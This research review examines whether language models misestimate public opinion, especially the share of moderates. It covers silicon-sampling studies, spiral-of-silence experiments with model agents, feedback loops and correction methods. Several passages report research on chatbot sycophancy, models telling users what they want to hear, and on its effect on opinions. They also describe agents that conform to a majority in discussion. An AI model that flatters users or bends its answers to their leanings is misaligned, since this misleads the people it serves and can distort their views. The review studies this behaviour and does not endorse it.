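*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* provides the widest evidence that a moderate average can hide strong positions on single issues. It covers the opinions models express, not their estimates of public opinion. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 43 models how they would vote on bills in Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study.

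On the bills, most models fell between the two parties, partly because they sided with Democrats on some and Republicans on others, often where the text gave little hint of which party took which side. On the survey questions, every model was on the Democratic side. Across models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, and these positions would partly cancel out in an overall score.

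The same thing happened in replies to 883 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three language models classed each reply as liberal, conservative or neutral. The original replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were liberal more often than conservative, by 6.3 percentage points, and new replies from Grok 4.1 Fast by a similar 7.1 points. The balance of left and right does not show how often the models took a side, which was in 34% of replies for Grok and only 19% for the older models.

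Aldahoul and colleagues also examined when the leftward lean appears by giving the survey questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The base versions were mostly near the political centre and gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned versions were close to strong Democrats and much more consistent. The order of the answers did not explain this difference, because the researchers tried both orders and excluded a fourth model that always chose "support" or "oppose" according to which came first. The result suggests that text from the web is not the main source of the lean in these models' expressed opinions. The test provides little evidence about moderates, because each question offered only two sides.

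### Newer models and other countries

Most of the tests above used models from 2024 or earlier, and nearly all concerned Americans. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) tested GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, on the World Values Survey in Singapore. They described each of the 2,012 respondents to the model by 14 traits and had it answer 27 questions as that person, 30 times each. Its average answers were off by 0.40 standard deviations when they asked a few questions at a time, and by 0.37 when they used a single long prompt for each person.

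Some of these errors changed which side had the majority. When real Singaporeans were asked whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted people, disagreement led by 48 percentage points. Among simulated Singaporeans, agreement led by 76 points with short prompts and by 30 with the long prompt. On whether immigrants fill important jobs, agreement led by 24 points in the survey, but virtually every simulated person agreed. Almost none chose the survey's middle answer, "hard to say", which can mean uncertainty as well as a moderate view.

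The errors went in both directions. With short prompts, simulated Singaporeans were more accepting of divorce and homosexuality than real ones, but stricter about crime. Real respondents rated benefits fraud 2.5 on average, on a scale where 1 means "never justifiable", while simulated respondents rated it 1.0. On 9 of the 27 questions, the simulated average was at the end of the scale, so almost all simulated respondents must have given the same answer. Lam and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 still understates how much opinions vary.

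Single answers fitted the real distributions much worse in the 63 countries that Chen and colleagues studied than in the United States. Asking for probabilities again removed most of the error, except for the smallest Llama model, which rarely followed the format.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests the prediction about middle answers more directly and finds the opposite. On average, simulated respondents chose the midpoint of answer scales 17 percentage points too often and the two ends 22 points too rarely. This does not prove that moderate views are common in the model's training text, because a model may default to the midpoint when uncertain. But anyone who used these simulated respondents to describe the public would overestimate the share of moderates.

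Not every study finds a severe loss of variety. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept about 84% of the variation in people's answers. A random forest, a standard statistical method that the researchers trained on data from the same population, kept only 72%. But the random forest correctly predicted 58% of individuals' answers, compared with 52% for the language models. This is the trade-off that Li and colleagues describe, and it shows that any method built to guess individuals can lose variety.

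Simulated respondents can give each answer at a realistic rate and still combine answers in unrealistic ways. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measured how well they cover the combinations of answers that real people give. In the main tests, every language model did worse than a simple program that drew each answer separately from the real percentages, as if a person's views on different questions were unrelated. For example, a simulation could include the right share of people who want strict immigration controls and the right share who want higher taxes, but nobody who wants both, a person pollsters might class as a moderate.

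Some of the older results are more likely than others to apply to current models. The lack of variety in persona sampling probably does apply, since researchers have found it in ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4, and the larger models in Chen and colleagues' tests exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest. The error about Harris is the least likely to apply, because she was a new candidate and the models had little information about her. The finding that direct estimation produces slightly too much spread comes from one small model from 2024. Researchers would need to repeat that test on current models, with a middle option on every question, before it could provide much evidence for or against the hypothesis.

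| Study | Models and method | Middle answers | Spread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | Nine configurations from 2024, direct estimation | No middle option | Not tested | Too high for Harris, mixed for Trump |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, direct estimation | Not reported | Slightly too wide | Worst for conservatives |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, persona sampling | Not reported | Far too narrow | Usually worse than direct estimation |
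| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, token probabilities for personas | Depends on how detailed the personas are | Too narrow within groups | Main answer changes with the detail |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-4o, detailed personas | Too few extreme ratings | Too narrow within parties | Gap between parties too small or about right on two measures |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 4.5 and 4.6, Llama 3, personas | Not reported | Groups too distinct | Overall shares close when models give probabilities |
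| Lam and colleagues | GPT-5.4, personas, Singapore | Absent on some questions | Too narrow | Errors in both directions |
| *Plausible but Not Valid* | Several models, simulated respondents | Too many | Too narrow | Not covered here |

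## Where does the comparison with human silence fail?

A language model has no friends or reputation to lose, so Noelle-Neumann's reason for falling silent cannot apply to it. The silent-moderates hypothesis does not require the model to fall silent, because the people who write the training text do that and the model only misjudges the public. In a human spiral of silence, the same people misjudge the public and fall silent, which is why the process can reinforce itself.

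| Step | Among people | In a model or its data | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of isolation | People fear losing the company and respect of others | Some writers of the training text felt this fear | RLHF favours answers that people like, but the model belongs to no group that could shut it out |
| Reading the climate of opinion | People notice which views they hear around them and in the media | Pretraining fits the frequencies of words in the corpus | The corpus is much larger and more varied than one person's surroundings, and it stops at a fixed date |
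| The choice to speak | People who feel outnumbered say less | Writers choose whether to post | A model answers most prompts, and its refusals come from training, not from feeling outnumbered |
| Feedback | Silence makes a view look weaker, which silences more people | Models influence users, and some of their output enters later training text | The process passes through many more steps and takes months or years |

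### A spiral among model agents

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, tried to produce a spiral among models. They had 100 agents, all copies of one model, rate the same film one after another from 1 to 10. The films came out after 12 January 2025, too late for the models to have learned their reputations in training. In some conditions each agent saw the average of all earlier ratings, and in some each had a persona, such as a computer enthusiast who wants a faster machine.

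The researchers counted ratings of 6 or more as positive and the rest as negative. After each rating, they recorded the larger side's share of all ratings so far. For example, if 40 of the first 50 ratings were positive, the majority's share was 80%. The Mann–Kendall statistic compares every pair of these shares, adding one if the later share is higher and subtracting one if it is lower. A large positive total means that the majority kept growing. The researchers also measured how closely the last 30 ratings clustered. The table gives the typical results for GPT-4o mini and a small Mistral model.

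| | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| With earlier ratings | Early disagreement, then a growing majority and near-consensus | Agreement with whichever side led at the start, and little change afterwards |
| Without earlier ratings | Lasting disagreement and no trend | Nearly identical ratings from the start, usually positive |

Only the first combination, with both personas and earlier ratings, looks like a spiral. Personas create the initial disagreement, and the running average draws later agents towards the side that is ahead. There is hardly any minority to win over without personas, and agents can't tell which side is ahead unless they see earlier ratings. A second measure of the trend, a rank correlation between the majority's share and time, is less informative. It was close to its maximum of 1 even when the ratings never changed, probably because of how the calculation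 ranks ties.

None of the agents fell silent, because the prompt required each one to give a whole number. They could conform, but they had no way to abstain. The prompt also presented the running average as the film's average rating, which even a reviewer with no fear of isolation might treat as evidence of quality. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) describes a simulation closer to the theory, in which agents can weigh the support they perceive and the risk of isolation before speaking, but its designers built in those reasons for silence.

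The experiment provides little evidence about training data, because Zhong and colleagues did not train any models or vary what they had learned. They told the agents the state of opinion directly. Their results suggest that models move towards the majority when they are told what it is, which could matter on a forum where many of the users are AI agents. The results don't show that a model misjudges the public because some people never posted.

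### Majorities should be loud

Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts that if everyone judges the climate of opinion correctly, the majority will speak more, and anyone who counts voices will overestimate its size. Moderates are the largest group on some questions, including Gallup's on abortion, so the theory seems to predict too many moderate views in the training text.

In the theory, though, silence depends on whether people *think* they are outnumbered. In the Reddit survey by Zhao and colleagues, about 47% of people who felt in the majority would probably post, compared with 28% of those who felt outnumbered. At those rates, if 60% of the public is moderate and everyone judges the majority correctly, moderates will be 72% of the people who post. If moderates wrongly feel outnumbered and everyone else wrongly feels supported, moderates will be 47% of those who post. The same tendency to stay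 silent can therefore make moderates look more or less common than they are.

People do sometimes underestimate how many others share their view, as American opinion on a carbon tax shows, but there is little direct evidence that moderates feel outnumbered. The hypothesis may not require them to, because hostility or lack of interest may keep moderates quiet even if they know they are the majority. Either would explain their silence better than the spiral of silence does.

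### A model learns who says what

Pretraining can teach a model which words are likely in different contexts, such as an angry forum thread or an article that begins "A new Gallup poll finds". A model could learn that most people in the thread are furious without treating them as typical of the country.

Research on colours shows that a model can overcome a skew in its training text. People seldom mention what everyone knows, a tendency called *reporting bias*. In Google's collection of digitized books, for example, "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) proposed that language models inherit this bias, and compared their answers with the colours people had chosen for objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with larger models. For objects with one typical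 colour, phrase counts from the books gave the right answer 44% of the time, and small models did no better. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were right 82% and 81% of the time.

Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn how writers use words like "most", which seldom appear with unusual colours. The models may also have memorized longer passages that state the typical colour. Either could help models estimate public opinion, since a question about what most Americans think is more like a poll report than like an insult in a thread.

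But naming the usual colour of a banana is easier than estimating what share of the public is moderate. Even the best model's ranking of colours had a correlation of only 0.66 with people's judgements across all the objects. Reporting bias can also persist in other subjects. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones partly because unusual events get more attention in text.

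Linking opinions to groups can also lead a model to caricature those groups. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* compared chatbots playing a typical Democrat and a typical Republican with real partisans on six questions about environmentally friendly shopping. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Democrats averaged 4.15 and real Republicans 3.73, a gap of 0.42. The chatbots scored 4.58 and 3.08, a gap of 1.49. The model correctly portrayed Democrats as caring more, but made the gap about three and a half times as large as it was among real partisans.

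### Polls are in the training text too

Someone scrolling through a feed sees mostly posts, whereas a model's training text also includes opinion polls, research on silent majorities and articles about how unrepresentative social media is. A model could use these to correct the impression the posts give.

Polls can't fully correct a model's picture of public opinion. They cover only some of the questions people argue about, they go out of date, and many offer no middle answer. Web access, which lets a model look up new polls, did not reliably improve estimates in the 2024 election. Articles about a silent majority are also of mixed value, because politicians and columnists often use the phrase to claim hidden support for their own side.

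A model may also combine polls with posts. If a poll finds that 50% of people are moderate and the posts suggest 33%, a model that weights them equally will estimate about 42%. The hypothesis would then be partly right even though the training text contained the correct figure.

### Text can be missing for other reasons

People may write nothing because they don't care about an issue, have no internet access or think their view is too obvious to mention. Zhao and colleagues distinguish opinions that people are uncomfortable sharing from opinions that a community doesn't accept at all. Filtering may also remove much of what moderates do write.

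Why people don't post makes no difference to a count of moderate documents, but it affects whether the shortage can grow. Fear depends on what people think others believe, so a wrong estimate could silence more of them. People who lack internet access or never cared about politics won't write less because a model has underestimated the number of moderates. Lack of interest seems to be the more common reason moderates in particular post less.

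### Talking to a model can change opinions

For the feedback loop to work, models would have to influence people, and those people would have to change what they write. There is much more evidence for the first step. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers compared the results with earlier *deliberative polls* on the same 65 proposals, in which a random sample of citizens answered the same questions before and after reading balanced material, discussing the issues and questioning experts.

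On average, the models moved opinions in directions similar to those in the deliberative polls, but they did not make people's opinions more alike. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's answers rose by 0.11 for proposals about American politics and by 0.10 for proposals about chatbots, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was statistically significant compared with people's answers before the conversations, but not compared with the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican hardly changed, whereas the deliberative polls had reduced it by 0.31 points.

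Hewitt and colleagues suggest that *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, might explain the lack of convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested its effects on about 1,500 Americans. Each participant considered ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger, and said which way they leaned. For some decisions, they then talked to a chatbot before choosing. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported their initial leaning. Even so, the conversations narrowed the gap between people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the gap to widen.

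When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the supporting share rose to 77% and the narrowing largely disappeared. Other experiments suggest that strong sycophancy can polarize people. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite.

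The two large studies may not conflict. A conversation can bring the averages of two camps closer together while spreading people out within each camp, and a choice about shares may respond to facts more readily than an opinion on taxes. Neither study supports a confident claim that ordinary chatbots are polarizing the public.

Models can also influence people who never ask for an opinion. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), readers' views moved towards the position of a summary above their search results. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes an experiment in which writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. Distrust limits such effects. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive when people were warned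 that it was biased against their party.

### Models can change beliefs about other people

A spiral of silence depends on what people think others believe. Few of these studies measure this, but *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* does. In one of its experiments, 500 partisans estimated the other party's answers before and after talking for ten minutes to a chatbot that played a member of that party. Their estimates became 0.39 points more accurate on the five-point scale, and Democrats, who had been further off, improved more than Republicans. This experiment had no control group. In a later experiment, most of the extra warmth people felt towards the other party faded within a week, and the researchers did not test whether the more accurate beliefs lasted longer.

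Conlon and Schwardmann also paid participants for accurate guesses about what others had chosen. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who leaned opposite ways made guesses that were 0.11 standard deviations closer together, though not necessarily correct.

An accurate summary of a vocal group could make that group seem more representative than it is. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes an AI tool that summarizes residents' comments at council meetings, so it can't include anyone who didn't speak. After 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle tried it, the share who thought the speakers advocated for issues they cared about rose from 49% to 62%.

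Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot can also affect whose opinions people see (*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*). They gave some of their 1,265 participants a chatbot that argued for the correct answer to factual questions about politics, and these participants then chose to follow other people with more accurate beliefs. A chatbot that gives a false picture of public opinion might have the opposite effect, but the researchers didn't test one or ask participants about other people's opinions.

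No experiment seems to have tested whether everyday chatbot use changes how many moderates people think there are, or whether moderates then post less.

### Does the loop close?

Text written by models does reach the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The estimated share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia, and 27.5% on the least connected. These estimates cover pages on every subject, so they don't measure how much political opinion comes from models.

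AI help may also make opinions look stronger than they are. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write about political proposals and then edit a model's version until it reflected their view. Most left the model's text unchanged, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. On a 100-point scale, readers who didn't know which version was which rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

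Warning writers about the exaggeration made no difference, and neither did instructing the model to preserve their position. When Röttger and colleagues generated several versions and picked the one likely to distort the writer's position least, the exaggeration fell by about half, but fewer writers preferred the result. A moderate who uses such a tool could add a stronger opinion to the web than the one they hold, much as in preference falsification but without social pressure.

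Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model the whole loop mathematically. Many users and one AI model estimate an unknown quantity. The model learns from the users' beliefs, and the users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they already thought. Everyone therefore counts the same evidence more than once. If there are n users, the model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's a weight of λ₂, a full round trip multiplies the influence of an old belief by

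n · λ₁ · λ₂.

If the result is at most 1, new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth, but if it is above 1, they become ever more certain of something false. With 100 users, the result is 0.81 when both weights are 0.09 and 1.21 when both are 0.11. This assumes that nobody notices the repetition or corrects for it.

The loop in this theory leads to agreement rather than two hostile camps. Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 users who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had learned from them, and on all four topics the group ended up near one extreme. Evidence from real users is mixed. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when new versions arrived, but only two of six checks on individual users were statistically significant.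 The variety of concepts people mention is also only a rough guide to how varied their opinions are.

A spiral among moderates would need a strong response at every step. Suppose moderates are half the public, everyone posts at the 47% rate from the Reddit survey, and a model underestimates the moderate share by 10 points. If this convinces a tenth of moderates that they are outnumbered, and the rate for that tenth drops to 28%, the moderate share of people who post falls from 50% to 49%. Even if the next model fully reproduces that change, its error grows by only one point. If each later round adds a tenth as much as the one before, the error settles at about 11 points. If every moderate felt outnumbered and posted at the lower rate, moderates would still be 37% of the people who post.

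## Can a model's estimate of public opinion be corrected?

A wrong estimate can mislead people even if the error never grows. Developers could try to correct it in the training text, in the preference labels or in the estimate itself. If the silent-moderates hypothesis is right, they would need a survey, because reweighting the text cannot recover the views of people who wrote nothing.

### Reweighting the text

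In a corpus that counts every document equally, someone who writes 100 posts has 100 times the influence of someone who writes one. Developers could instead count each writer once, then weight groups of writers, such as age groups, to match the census.

In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) used this approach to forecast the 2024 US presidential election. A language model turned the posts and images of 1,054 X users into survey-like answers, and Cerina weighted the users to represent each state. The poll correctly predicted 50 of 51 contests (counting Washington, D.C.), although most were never in serious doubt. Cerina describes the weighting as a remedy for "observable" selection biases, meaning those arising from traits a researcher can see.

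Such traits may not explain why moderates stay silent. In the invented example below, half of 1,000 people are moderates, and in every age group moderates are half as likely to write as everyone else.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Moderates | 200 | 300 |
| Moderates who write | 50 | 30 |
| Others who write | 150 | 40 |
| Moderate share of writers | 25% | 43% |

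If each moderate writer produces two documents and every other writer produces six, moderates account for 12% of the documents. Counting each writer once raises their share to 30%, and giving the two age groups equal weight raises it to 34%. The remaining 16 points come from differences between people who write and people of the same age who don't, so weighting by age can't remove them.

A researcher who knew that moderates were half as likely to write could get exactly 50% by counting each moderate writer twice and then giving the age groups equal weight. But that knowledge has to come from a survey that includes people who don't write. Weighting also can't correct the estimate for a group that has no moderate writers.

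In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023), Cerina and Duch treat this as a general problem with online samples, in which a person's chance of appearing depends on the opinion being measured. They added a correction that outperformed ordinary weighting and often came close to random sampling. The correction follows a method by political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng, which needs an outside figure for how common the outcome is. Election results provide that figure for votes, but for moderate opinions it can only come from a poll.

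Simply reducing the influence of prolific users may achieve little. *Whom Should We Sense in "Social Sensing"* (2015) tested this on tweets about health, with a formula that gave a user with 90 tweets twice the weight of one with 9,990. The weighting had no significant effect on accuracy. Reweighting a pretraining corpus by writer would also be difficult, because many web pages don't name an author.

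### Better panels and fuller labels

Preference labels are easier to correct, since developers choose whom to ask. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues paid labellers between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, and collected 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset records disagreement about the same answers, though ten people give only a rough measure of how much the public disagrees.

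The candidate answers matter as well as the panel. Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour particular values, such as tradition, using prompts from the PRISM dataset. The trained models did little better than chance against the originals when the candidate answers were ordinary, but won about 70% to 90% of comparisons when the answers were deliberately varied. A language model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so this experiment tested the candidate answers, not the panel.

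Preference collapse can still erase minority views even when the labels are good. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a standard reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average share of labellers who prefer an answer to each alternative. In the earlier example of labellers who split 40–20–40, the middle answer has a Borda count of 60% and each wing's answer has 45%.

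Their alternative gives each answer a range of scores, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. An answer that half the labellers love and half hate gets a large σ, while one that everybody finds acceptable gets a small σ, even if their means are equal.

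Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic data in which labellers had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which criterion applied. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected the mixture. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of their score range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

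The method can flag a divisive answer, but it doesn't estimate how many people hold each view. It also treats the scores of different answers as independent, so it can't record that the same people like the left answer and dislike the right one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons between answers can't always reveal which one people value most on average. They also point out that labellers may gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

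### Asking what other people think

Labelling projects could ask people which answer they prefer and what share of other people would prefer it. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a moderate answer but guess, on average, that only 35% do. The 25-point gap directly measures pluralistic ignorance. For Americans' views on a carbon tax, the gap is 30 points. A gap is the strongest evidence of pluralistic ignorance when the guess falls on the wrong side of 50%, since people who are merely unsure also underestimate large majorities.

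Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, find correct answers to factual questions by comparing how many people give each answer with how many people are predicted to give it. Most people they asked said, wrongly, that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In their illustration, 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say "yes" if it were not. People who know these figures but don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is the *surprisingly popular* answer.

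Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, choosing the surprisingly popular answer, meaning the one more people gave than respondents predicted, produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split. An opinion isn't correct just because it is surprisingly popular. On a political question, people's own answers give the share holding each opinion, which is what a model should estimate, and their predictions show how far they misjudge that share.

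The same two questions can also encourage honesty. The *Bayesian truth serum*, an earlier scoring rule by Prelec, rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by

ln(actual share / predicted share).

If 60% choose the moderate answer and everyone predicted 35%, that answer scores 0.54 and the alternative scores −0.49. A moderate who feels outnumbered would therefore score lower by choosing the alternative. In theory, honesty is the best strategy in a large group if everyone else is honest too.

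In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) turned this rule into a training reward by treating several answers from one model as the respondents. On true-or-false questions, the training reduced how often the model changed its answer under user pressure from 23% to 4%. It took considerably more computation than methods that use correct answers. It also added no information about the public, because all the respondents were copies of the model.

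Asking other people to predict a group's views is no substitute for recruiting members of that group. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Democrats and independents largely agreed about what Republicans would find offensive but were often wrong. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) found that independents predicted each party's judgements better than members of the other party did.

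Models can make the same mistake when they see only what others say openly. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the AI agents in each group privately opposed a policy. After a discussion in which many conformed, the researchers asked dissenting agents what share of the group opposed it. The average guess was 66% for GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. The 42% figure is doubtful because the paper also reports that only 0.1% of Kimi agents guessed below 50%.

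### Training on survey answers

The easiest way to improve an estimate is to ask the model for percentages, which *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* found more accurate than persona sampling. Developers can also train a model on survey results, as Suh and colleagues did with SubPOP, a dataset that includes 3,229 training questions from Pew's panel and the answers of 22 groups, such as Democrats and Southerners. Training moves the model's probability for each answer towards the percentage of the group that chose it.

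On questions absent from the training data, Llama-3-70B's average Wasserstein distance from people's answers fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Two samples of real people differ by 0.031, so this closed about 41% of the gap between the model's original distance and that level. The distance fell by a similar proportion on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. A smaller model also improved on groups absent from its training data.

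For that smaller model, Llama-2-7B, the distance fell from 0.151 to 0.094 for self-described moderates and from 0.208 to 0.107 for very conservative people. Moderates had the lowest distance of the five ideological groups both before and after training. These figures don't show whether the model gave too few middle answers.

More training data would improve the estimates, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that reducing Mistral-7B's error from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data, or roughly 80,000 questions. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) found that survey-trained models could fill in missing years for existing questions but performed only modestly on questions that no survey had asked.

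Another approach trains a separate model on each person's or party's answers. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) does this for 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. Each model writes a short argument before it answers, and training rewards answers that match the real ones. The table gives results for the largest model tested. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and counts every answer option equally, so a model can't score well if it never picks a rare one.

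| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | American respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Prompt containing the person's other answers | 66 | 26 | 19 |
| Training on example arguments | 68 | 52 | 39 |
| Example arguments, then rewarded reasoning | 71 | 53 | 45 |

Rewarded reasoning helped in all three cases, but the American score is still low. In a detailed analysis, a smaller model recognized neutral answers less often than "yes" or "no", and did worst for people who gave many neutral answers. Berdoz and colleagues point out that "neutral" can mean uncertainty or unwillingness to commit, and they also coded some mild opinions as neutral. The Swiss data had no neutral answers, which probably explains part of the higher Swiss score.

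The models also got the Swiss candidates' overall positions wrong. On a political map, models of right-wing candidates shifted left, while models of left-wing and centrist candidates shifted right. A set of such models could therefore look too moderate overall and still miss neutral answers to particular questions. The method is also expensive, since simulating a poll of 1,000 people would require training 1,000 models and collecting dozens of answers from each person.

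### Combining a poll with predictions

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small poll to correct a model's predictions for a much larger group whose age, education and other traits are known. The estimate is

average prediction for the large group + average of (real answer − prediction) in the poll.

Suppose a model predicts that 35% of the large group are moderates. It predicts 36% for the people polled, but the poll finds that 50% of them are moderates. Adding this 14-point difference to the 35% gives a corrected estimate of 49%.

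In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this on two Pew questions, using 100 people's answers to make the correction. One question asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents', and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The table shows the error in the estimated average answer as a percentage of the real average.

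| How the model made predictions | Living standards, alone | Living standards, corrected | Supreme Court, alone | Supreme Court, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on SubPOP | 45% | 4% | 33% | 3% |
| Training on the panel's earlier answers | 34% | 2% | 63% | 3% |
| Descriptions of people's traits | 48% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Personas based on earlier answers | 50% | 4% | 20% | 8% |

The SubPOP rows show that a method can improve average accuracy over hundreds of questions and still fail badly on a particular one. The accuracy of the corrected figures comes mostly from the 100 people's answers. The correction method multiplies every prediction by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The average weight was about 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the predictions had little effect. The corrected estimates were about as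 precise as a poll of 101 to 106 people. With a weight of 1, they were less precise than the 100 answers alone.

A correction for the whole population can make a subgroup's estimate worse. In a test on a diet survey, such a correction increased the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3% while reducing the error for six other groups. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 people's answers between training and correction, the error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

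Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 survey measures. If predictions explain a share R² of the variation in answers and the large group is big enough, a poll of n people becomes as precise as one of

n / (1 − R²).

If a model's predictions have an R² of 0.10 with people's answers, combining them with 1,000 interviews gives about the same precision as 1,111 interviews alone. For 37 opinion measures in the General Social Survey, statistical models trained on earlier surveys increased the effective sample size by an average of 7.5%. The best language model increased it by 2.8%, equivalent to about 100 extra interviews in a survey of 3,544 people. The gains were larger for some questions, such as whether marijuana should be legal, but many political attitudes were hard to predict from the available traits.

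Wei and Zhu caution that the method doesn't correct for people who refuse to take the survey. If moderates are less likely to respond, the method's estimate will be more precise but still biased. SubPOP has the same weakness because it treats published survey results as the truth.

### Should a model follow the majority?

One objection to all these methods is that a model shouldn't copy majority opinion. Majorities can be unjust or mistaken, and a widely used model that repeated their views might make those views harder to change. Mytsyk and colleagues cite researchers who warn that taking the most common answer can amplify shared misconceptions.

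This is a good objection to using polls to train the opinions a model expresses, but it doesn't apply to the model's estimates of public opinion. A historian can report that most Americans disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958 without sharing their view. Similarly, a model can estimate support for a carbon tax at 67% and then set out the case against one. It needs the correct figure even to tell users that a majority is mistaken.

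Models can already describe views they don't normally express, such as the traditional ones that appeared when Zhang and colleagues asked for diverse values. But training a model on surveys to predict public opinion could also change the opinions it expresses as its own. Training on SubPOP changes the same answer probabilities that researchers often treat as a model's own opinions, and 200 answers from right-leaning economists were enough to shift GPT-4.1's alignment scores. Developers who train on surveys should therefore test both the model's stated opinions and its estimates of public opinion, before and after training. They could also keep the survey-trained model separate and let a chatbot query it. Correcting predictions with a poll avoids the problem, because the correction is arithmetic applied to the predictions and leaves the model unchanged.
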